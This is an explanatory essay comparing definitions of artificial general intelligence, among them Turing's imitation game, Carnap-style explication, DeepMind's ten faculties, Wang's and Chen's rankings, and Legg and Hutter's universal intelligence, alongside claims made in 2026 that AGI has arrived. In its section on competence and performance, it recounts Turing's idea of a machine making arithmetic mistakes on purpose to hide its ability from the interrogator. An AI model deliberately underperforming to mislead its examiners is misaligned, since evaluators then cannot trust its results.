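# How definitions of general intelligence are chosen and used to judge AI progress

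## What has to be settled before calling an AI system generally intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad ability, in contrast to one that does a single kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A general system would also be able to draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and learn a card game from its rules. People disagree about how many kinds of task it must handle, and how well, so two people can accept every test result for a system and still reach different conclusions about whether it is AGI.

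A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text and can then answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. The researchers Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks judge such models by three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in a news item for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. In the researchers' assessment, the best models of 2026 already meet the lower two tiers. They conclude that these models are generally intelligent, because they hold that general intelligence does not require superintelligence.

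Google DeepMind published a different standard in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and holds that a system that lags behind people in any one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. One of the ten is learning, which the paper says should include keeping new knowledge and skills over time. Current models are weak at this. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has named continuous learning among the unsolved problems, and that a model does not automatically update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, so the conclusion that today's models fall short is an inference from their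 framework, but it is hard to see how a model with that gap could meet the standard.

Each side can accept the facts that the other relies on. DeepMind can accept the olympiad medals, and Chen and colleagues can accept that the models do not retain what they learn in use, because the three tiers, as Johnson describes them, do not require this. The two sides would have to argue about the definitions, since more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

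### Four kinds of definition

Someone who writes "AGI means ..." may be doing any of four things, and each is open to a different objection.

A report of usage describes how people already use a word. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, opens by reporting that people commonly use the term to mean a hypothetical system that does at least as well as humans on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". You can challenge such a report by finding people who use the word differently, which is easy for AGI. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, wrote in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that it has no broadly accepted precise definition, only several closely related meanings. One is the same rough sort of general intelligence as humans have. Another is intelligence "not tied to a highly specific set of tasks", which does not mention humans.

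A stipulation announces how a writer will use a word. The same METR briefing stipulates that, for the rest of the document, AGI means AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects that last for months. A stipulation can't be false, but it can mislead readers who return to the ordinary sense of the word. METR's two senses cover different systems, since a model that matched an average office worker on most mental tasks, taken one at a time, would fit the reported usage but not the stipulation. Anyone who repeats a forecast about AGI therefore has to include the forecaster's stipulation.

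An explication, in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's sense, replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. Unlike a pure stipulation, it stays connected to the old concept, and Carnap proposed criteria for judging how well it does its job. DeepMind's ten faculties are an explication because they replace a vague notion of general intelligence with a list of separately testable abilities, for the purpose of tracking progress. Burnell and colleagues present the list as a practical framework for evaluation and say it is not a definitive account of cognition.

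An operational definition of general intelligence specifies an observation that settles whether a system qualifies. One example is the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as the idea that AGI has arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. METR's briefing mentions a financial test, $100 billion in profits. Either test would settle an argument quickly, but it is not obvious that either measures intelligence. A company might earn the money from a few narrow products, and a program that outdid every living mathematician would fail the coffee test if it had no arms.

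A proposal can be of more than one kind. DeepMind's list of faculties is an explication, and the test protocol that comes with it is an attempt to make the list operational.

### Turing's substitute for a definition

The best-known operational proposal is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" He rejected defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use, because the answer would then depend on "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one he considered closely related and relatively unambiguous.

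Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both and tries to work out from their typed answers which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Separately from this criterion, he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

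In Turing's imitation game, answers are typed so that appearance and voice don't affect the judgment. The game tests breadth because the interrogator may ask about nearly anything, from sonnets to chess problems. Turing recognized that a machine might think very differently from a human and lose the game for that reason. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, yet nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. The game therefore gives much better evidence when a machine succeeds than when it fails.

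The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to know that anyone thinks is to be that person. Examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by rote, and Turing expected most people to accept the same sort of evidence from a machine.

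Turing thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did expect that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction, whether or not anybody had defined the terms. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen titled a 2025 preprint, which METR cites, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Chen and colleagues call the bottom tier of their scheme "Turing-test level", which makes the test Turing proposed in place of the question an entry requirement.

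### The vocabulary of testing

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-level math word problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that researchers usually run a model on several benchmarks and treat the results together as evidence for or against "general" intelligence, largely without referring to the psychologists who have studied general intelligence in people.

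An AI system's score means little without a **human baseline**, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. They then report the percentage of that sample that the system outperforms. The choice of group matters a great deal, because a system that outperformed 60 per cent of these adults at reasoning might rank near the bottom among professional logicians.

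The **harness**, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act during a test, can greatly change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which the player has to explore an unfamiliar environment and infer its goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

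**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, its score measures searching rather than memory. Scores are also misleading when the questions have leaked into training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test items that no system has seen in training. Even with the same questions, an exam that is valid for people can be a poor test for machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on the bar exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do.

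The last distinction is between **competence**, the underlying ability, and **performance**, what a system does on a given occasion. In a specimen dialogue in Turing's paper, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and answers 105621 instead of 105721. The mistake may have been Turing's own, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, so that its accuracy would not give it away. Anyone who judged such a machine by its answers would underestimate its ability to add. Performance can also exceed competence, as when a model has memorised the answers. A single run is weak evidence either way, because the same system can give very different results when it repeats a complex task.

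### How the term AGI arose

The ambition to build a generally intelligent machine is as old as the field of AI, but early statements of it differ on how capable the machine must be. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) collects several. John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name rests on the conjecture that a machine can be made to simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote of machines whose range of problems would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", which specifies breadth but not a level of performance. In 1965, I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which sets the level above the best human in every intellectual activity.

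The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues leave out "industrial or military" when they quote the definition, which removes the purpose for which Gubrud framed it.

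Nobody seems to have noticed his coinage at the time. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) instead credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss with coining the term together in 2002. Goertzel liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure, but immediately conceded that no real intelligence is totally general.

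The book's 2007 definition differs from Gubrud's. It requires systems to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", to solve varied complex problems, and to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. A factory controller with no understanding of itself might meet Gubrud's definition but would fail the book's, while a curious machine much slower than the human brain might meet only the book's. By 2014 Goertzel's own definition was looser and did not mention self-understanding. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes him as asking for "a general scope" and skill at "generalization across various goals and contexts".

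Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on among researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of AI's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" for everybody else's work. In 1970, Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and "grease a car", but robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry. Mitchell says common definitions of AGI have since shrunk to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

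Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter ties AGI to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI that had AGI among its aims, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The same paper quotes the AI Now Institute's verdict that AGI is "purely a marketing term", which is too strong as history because researchers had used the term for more than a decade before companies put money into it. But the term is no longer only a label for a research programme, since a later deal between the two companies depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI, according to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*. In September 2026 the term appeared in headlines such as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

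### Three questions inside one

"Is this system AGI?" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

One question is what to measure. The definitions above variously use conversation, mental faculties, learning to solve new problems, and paid work. Most of them consider only what a system does, and Burnell and colleagues state that their framework ignores how the system does it. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a particular kind of inner process will consider any test of behavior alone irrelevant.

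The required level of performance also has to be settled. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that beats the median of their human sample in all ten faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. METR stipulates expert level, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass everyone. People who agree entirely on what to measure can still disagree about which level counts as general intelligence, and no measurement can settle that disagreement.

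The last thing to settle is who is entitled to say that a system meets the standard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra's release, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said that AGI had arrived. Hassabis, who runs a competing laboratory, still expects it in 2028 or 2029. All three could be right, but each has money or reputation at stake, which is a reason to want the independent third party that Burnell and colleagues call for to audit both the tasks and the results. An auditor can only check a claim against a test and a threshold that somebody has already set, and AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified one.

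## Criteria for choosing a definition

Carnap faced a similar problem with the word "probability". When he wrote *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), scholars were defending rival definitions of it. Before offering his own, he worked out criteria for a good definition of such a word. Several writers on AI have since borrowed these criteria, usually with changes, some of which affect the result.

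### Explication and its four criteria

One of Carnap's examples of explication is the word "fish". In its old everyday sense, it covered whales and seals because they live in the sea. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves these mammals out. They accepted this departure from the old usage because the new concept is more useful in their science.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes Carnap's view that it makes no good sense to ask whether the zoologists were right. (Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo is not the Chen who proposed the three tiers of evidence.) A solution can be right or wrong only if the problem is exact, and the everyday meaning of "fish" is too blurred to settle whether a whale must count. People can still ask whether the new concept is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another one, and they can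 get the answer wrong. For example, a zoologist who sorted sea animals by colour would have a clear concept but could say almost nothing about the animals with it.

*Working Definition*, a page of an online book on theories of intelligence, quotes Carnap's four requirements. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap permitted considerable differences. Exactness requires rules for using the concept that are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules. A fruitful concept helps scientists state many general laws. Simplicity comes last, because Carnap wanted a concept to be only as simple as the other three requirements allow. The $100 billion profit test for AGI shows why one criterion is not enough, because it is simple and fairly exact but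 has little similarity to anything people mean by intelligence.

Carnap also looked at what his opponents were trying to define. Chen recounts that Carnap found two concepts behind their definitions of probability: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. He held that no broader concept covers both, so people who argue about probability without saying which they mean will run into trouble.

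Explication, which means replacing an informal concept with a precise one, sometimes works so well that the choice of definition hardly matters. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an "effective procedure", a calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Turing and others proposed several mathematical definitions of this idea, which turned out to be equivalent. "Feasible" computation is harder to define. Theorists usually count a problem as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length, but in one specialism even reading the whole input counts as too slow. Ladha and colleagues think that formalising a concept like this often sharpens one use of it at the expense of others, so it requires a decision about which use to favour. AGI looks much more like feasibility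 than like effective procedure, since the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another.

### Wang's application to AI

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, applies the four criteria to AI. He first separates dictionary definitions, which report how a word is used, from the working definitions that researchers adopt for their own projects. A dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since the term covers whatever AI researchers have been doing. Wang looks instead for a good working definition of intelligence, because a project that adopted the dictionary definition as its goal would fall into chaos.

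Wang takes similarity to mean that a definition ordinary humans fail to meet is about something else, and one that no non-human could ever meet is too narrow. The definition must also exclude a program that merely sorts a list. To be exact, it must not rely on equally vague words such as "mind" or "consciousness". Wang changes the criterion of fruitfulness the most. Carnap wanted a concept that helps to state laws, while Wang wants one that helps people who are building something decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore.

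To compare the existing definitions, Wang describes an agent by its sequences of percepts *P*, internal states *S* and actions *A*. Each kind of definition requires a computer to resemble a human in a different respect.

- If *P*, *S* and *A* must all be similar, the goal is to simulate the brain. Wang finds this too human-centred, and compares it to confusing the wish to fly with the wish to fly like a bird.
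- If only *P* and *A* must be similar, the goal is human-like behavior, as in Turing's game. An intelligent alien would probably fail.
- If the computer only has to reach similar solutions to particular problems, somebody must say which problems require intelligence. If they all do, AI is just another name for computing. If only those that machines can't yet solve do, each success removes a problem from the list.
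- If the computer must reproduce separate functions, such as learning or planning, researchers can perfect each one alone and then find that the pieces don't fit together.
- If a single principle must relate an agent's whole history of percepts to its whole history of actions, the definition can be general without copying humans. Sceptics doubt that anything so messy obeys a neat principle.

Wang's own definition of intelligence, as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, belongs to the last kind, as does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of their definition but faults it on similarity and fruitfulness because it allows unlimited computation. People do not usually consider checking every possibility and picking the best to be intelligent, and every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit.

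He acknowledges that a definition meets each criterion to some degree, that the criteria conflict with each other, and that the final choice is a kind of weighted sum whose weights "are decided subjectively". Readers can therefore accept his criteria and still reject his ranking.

The published commentaries support this. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, argued that Wang's definition fails his own criterion of exactness, because "adapt to its environment" and "insufficient knowledge and resources" become clear only after two and a half pages of explanation. Another commentary, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving task success a slightly larger role, which would better meet the similarity criterion by bringing the definition closer to how people speak of animals and human experts. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that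 Wang had defined only "intelligence" and not "AI", and that he had really offered a theory of intelligence. The second objection is less damaging than it sounds, since an explication is supposed to bring some theory with it, as the definition of temperature did.

Stone's larger objection is to the search for a single best definition. He wants many working definitions to coexist, because researchers with different definitions will investigate different aspects of intelligence. Wang accepts much of this. He says Legg and Hutter's definition differs from his own but expressly declines to call it wrong. However, he argues that a single project still needs one primary objective, because different definitions require different design decisions, and progress towards one may not be progress towards another. The two positions are compatible if a field can use several definitions while each project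 keeps to one.

### Chen's ranking of six definitions

Chen uses Wang's method for a different purpose, to compare the intelligence of humans with that of AI systems. This makes exactness harder to achieve, because a word must mean the same thing for both. "Arithmetic calculation" meets this requirement, but "memory" does not. An engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person, so a definition based on the word might measure two different things.

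Chen considers six candidate definitions of intelligence: IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. Chen rates prediction highly for what it explains and how easily it can be tested, but finds that it does not explain how a prediction leads to useful action. To address this, Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen concludes that this is the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with AI.

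The addition makes the definition less exact. It is fairly clear what it means for a person to benefit from a weather forecast, but much less clear what would count as a benefit to a language model. Chen also concedes that a definition's fruitfulness can only be known later, so any score for it is partly a guess. Wang and Chen start from the same four criteria, and each ends up preferring the definition he proposed. That doesn't make either ranking worthless, but the scoring would be more persuasive if someone who hadn't proposed a definition had done it.

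### Feasible, consistent, assessable

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argue that the field should adopt a goal other than AGI. They judge definitions by three criteria. A definition must be feasible, meaning that what it describes is possible in theory. It must be internally consistent, so that anything it calls general is general in a meaningful way. It must also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress and useful subgoals.

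All seven entries in their table fail, four on consistency, two on feasibility and one on assessability. The wording of OpenAI's charter appears twice under different attributions, marked inconsistent in one row and not assessable in another. The two verdicts are compatible because, according to a note, the table lists only one failure per entry. Readers therefore can't tell from the table which tests a definition would have passed.

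It is hard to see how any definition of AGI could meet Goldfeder and colleagues' criteria of feasibility and consistency. They call a definition with unlimited scope infeasible, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. They call a definition with limited scope inconsistent because it isn't really general.

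Definitions mostly fail the consistency test because of the word "general". One that fails requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". If its proponents renamed their target "educated-adult AI", the inconsistency would be gone, but every task, threshold and verdict would stay the same. Even the word "general" can be defended, since in ordinary English it seldom means unlimited, as in "general store".

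Goldfeder and colleagues expect critics to call this mere semantics. They reply that semantics matters a great deal when a field is naming its final goal, because a mistaken idea of generality makes it harder to see how a general system could be built and encourages people to aim at imitating humans. If they are right, the harm is misdirected research, which Wang's version of fruitfulness already covers, and showing that harm would require examples of researchers whom the word had misled.

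Goldfeder and colleagues apply the feasibility test to universal intelligence and reject it because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. This objection is decisive only against a definition that reserves the name "AGI" for a perfect score, since nothing could ever qualify. Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, such as "warm", from concepts that assign quantities, such as "temperature". Legg and Hutter propose a measure, which is the second kind, and a quantity can be useful even if nothing reaches its maximum. Speedometers, for example, are useful even though no car will ever reach the speed of light. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't imply that all systems would score the same on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the theorem gives every problem equal weight, while their measure gives simpler environments more.

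A measure needs scores that people can estimate for real systems. Legg and Hutter acknowledged, in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, that turning their definition into an effective test poses practical challenges. So the assessability objection is the one that holds, and assessability is also the most useful of the three tests. But Goldfeder and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that definitions based on learning have a clear metric in the speed of adaptation, while those based on performance face an endless list of benchmarks. Measuring the speed of adaptation still requires someone to choose which new tasks the system will adapt to.

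### Asking who wrote the definition

None of these criteria covers who proposes a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds this criterion in DAF-AGI, a framework intended to settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions and ran the demonstration alone. For now the framework is best used as a checklist because, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, independent raters still need to test it.

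The framework grades a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people would agree on the outcome of its test;
- whether it requires breadth that nobody can redraw after seeing the results;
- whether it states if a system must set its own goals;
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans;
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it or appeal against it, and who may change the rule. The audit produces no grade. A definition is less fit to be a public standard if its writers have an interest in the outcome, just as a safety standard is if the firm it regulates wrote it, though that interest does not make the definition false.

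The definitions based on parity with humans on psychological ability tests and on Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency each score high on three criteria and partial on two. The definition in OpenAI's charter scores partial on all five. The loosest family, which counts a system as AGI if it outperforms humans at many tasks, scores low on four. Aguilera Briones uses these scores to criticize the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. That claim doesn't require parity across the whole range of abilities, as the demanding psychological definition does, even though the phrase "well-educated adult" makes the two sound alike. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the looser definition, and newer systems would need to be scored again.

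A definition can do very well on the five criteria and still lack construct validity. Ability tests get a high mark for producing agreed results, but Aguilera Briones concedes that this does not show they measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

Auditing the definition is the more valuable addition. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe AI companies' definitions as political instruments that draw attention to certain capabilities and lend legitimacy to the companies' business models. A reader can take that seriously without assuming anyone is lying. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and a reader can ask who chose that measure and what it leaves out.

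### Whether intelligence is an essentially contested concept

Perhaps no criteria could produce agreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that competent speakers will always disagree about certain concepts in politics, art and morality. "Democracy" is a standard example. On Aguilera Briones's account, this is because such words both describe a thing and praise it. "Intelligent" is also a word of praise. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related argument in *Unsocial Intelligence*, which Aguilera Briones cites for the point that benchmarks contain contestable judgments about which capacities count. Suppose one system excels at solitary puzzles and another is good at calming frightened patients. An experiment can measure both skills but can't show which matters more to intelligence.

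Gallie also required that people who dispute a concept recognise a common exemplar of it, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether intelligence meets this condition. An ordinary human is a plausible exemplar of intelligence, since Wang rejects any definition under which an ordinary human is not intelligent. But there may be no common exemplar of *general* intelligence, because Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general.

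A less pessimistic diagnosis is that "AGI", like "probability", is one name for several concepts. One way to test this is to give each concept its own name and see what people still disagree about. DeepMind could call a system that matches people in all ten faculties "full-profile AI", and Chen, Belkin and their co-authors could pick another name for what satisfies their lower two tiers. Much of the disagreement about today's models would disappear. Some people would still fight over the term "AGI", because contracts, investment and public alarm are attached to it. Better benchmarks will not settle that remaining dispute, which looks contested in roughly Gallie's sense.

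Some definitions of AGI are better than others, even though people choose them rather than discover them. Legislators in many countries likewise chose 18 as the age when adulthood begins. Courts apply it without much trouble, and anyone who thinks it a bad choice can say why. A definition of AGI can also be workable and open to criticism if the people who choose it say what it is for and which abilities they have decided not to count.

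### One definition, three purposes

The table shows grades for how well the definition in OpenAI's charter suits three purposes, and compares it with two rival definitions. The grades are rough judgments, and a reader could reasonably raise or lower some of them by one step.

| Definition | Guiding research | Triggering a legal duty | Forecasting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Poor | Poor | Good |
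| Learning new skills efficiently | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Matching a well-educated adult on a full set of ability tests | Fair | Fair | Fair |

A research group needs a definition that helps it decide what to work on next, and the charter's definition helps very little. As Aguilera Briones points out, a firm may replace workers with a system simply because it is cheap and easy to scale, even if its mental abilities are far below theirs. Defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency at least lets researchers work on increasing how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience.

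A law might require a developer to admit outside inspectors once it has built AGI. If the law used the charter's wording, a court would have to decide which occupations count, how good the work must be, and how much supervision and expense are allowed. Much of the evidence would arrive only after businesses had put the system to work, which is late for an inspection. The developer would also have reasons to stall. Fletcher and Khan argue that the AGI threshold in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, where a declaration of AGI has contractual effects, may reward delay and vagueness. Learning efficiency is no better as a trigger, because a model that already knows how to break into a network can be dangerous even if it learns slowly.

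Ability tests suit the law better, since their content and human norms can be fixed in advance. But a law that demanded parity with humans on every test would miss a system with outstanding hacking skills and a poor long-term memory. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition intended to trigger protection early should tolerate some false alarms. A legislator who accepts this might set a lower bar on a few dangerous abilities, and would then not need the term "AGI" in the statute. Stone similarly thinks that AI as a whole is not one thing and that governments should regulate particular technologies sector by sector.

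The charter's definition is the best of the three for forecasting jobs because it is about work, but it needs changes. Aguilera Briones mentions a version that forecasters often use to estimate when AI could automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025. Naming the year keeps the list of jobs fixed as the economy changes. Even this version covers only what AI could do, and employers may take years to adopt it, so a forecast of unemployment needs a separate estimate of adoption. Learning efficiency would be a poor guide to job losses, since a system that learned slowly but already had most office skills could replace many clerks.

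## Definitions that do not refer to humans

OpenAI's charter compares an AI system with human workers, and the ability tests compare it with a well-educated adult. The best-known attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg, who suggested the name AGI, wrote it with Marcus Hutter, and the definition rests on Hutter's earlier theory of an ideal agent. They begin with an informal version: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then define each part of that sentence mathematically.

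### Universal intelligence, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, including a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands language, just as dog trainers use treats because dogs can't follow a verbal explanation.

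One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, sees the result, and gets a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ combines its results in all environments:

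$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which saves them from having to choose a discount for later rewards. The usual method shrinks rewards by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.95, an agent would not plan more than about 20 steps ahead, which is too few for some tasks.
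- $E$ is the set of all such environments that are computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of every response. Coin tosses qualify, because a program can calculate the odds even though it can't predict the result.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, which prints 0 in a loop. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly does not.
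- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. If simple environments carry the most weight, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well on average.

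An environment's weight depends only on how simple it is, meaning how briefly it can be described, and not on how easy it is for an agent. A complicated environment that gave the full reward whatever the agent did would be very easy, since doing nothing would be a perfect strategy.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

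### Estimating a number that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate the exact score of an ordinary agent either. A search can find a short program that describes the environment, but to find $K$ you would have to prove that no shorter program does. Running all the shorter programs wouldn't always prove this, because some might run forever and there is no general method for telling which.

Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence can be sound even if no test can fully check it, and they compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many. If mathematicians instead defined a random sequence as one that passes these tests, somebody could build a perfectly regular sequence that met the definition.

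For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, running the agent in the environment each one describes, and weighting the results by program length. $K$ could be replaced with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, which consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. In the examples that Legg and Hutter reprint, the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and the hardest items have a complexity of 14. They considered the results from human test-takers reasonable, and in 2007 they knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that the C-Test is passive, since the test-taker predicts sequences but never has to act on anything.

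In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn universal intelligence into a test. They describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer could produce estimates that get closer and closer to the true score but could never determine how close they were. Any real test also uses a finite sample of environments, so the examiner has to decide how to draw it.

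### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

To see how the weights matter, suppose there are three environments. A specialist does perfectly in environment A and very badly in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
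| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.5375. The generalist scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 and narrowly loses, although its plain average is higher (0.6 compared with 0.4). The specialist wins because the one thing it does well is the simplest.

Reversing the values of *K*, so that A has 3 and C has 1, lowers the specialist's score to 0.125 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.2 and leaves the generalist's at 0.525, even though neither agent has changed.

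*K* can change like this because a program's length depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the examiner uses to measure it. The program for chess is one word long in a language with a built-in command for chess, but takes pages in most languages.

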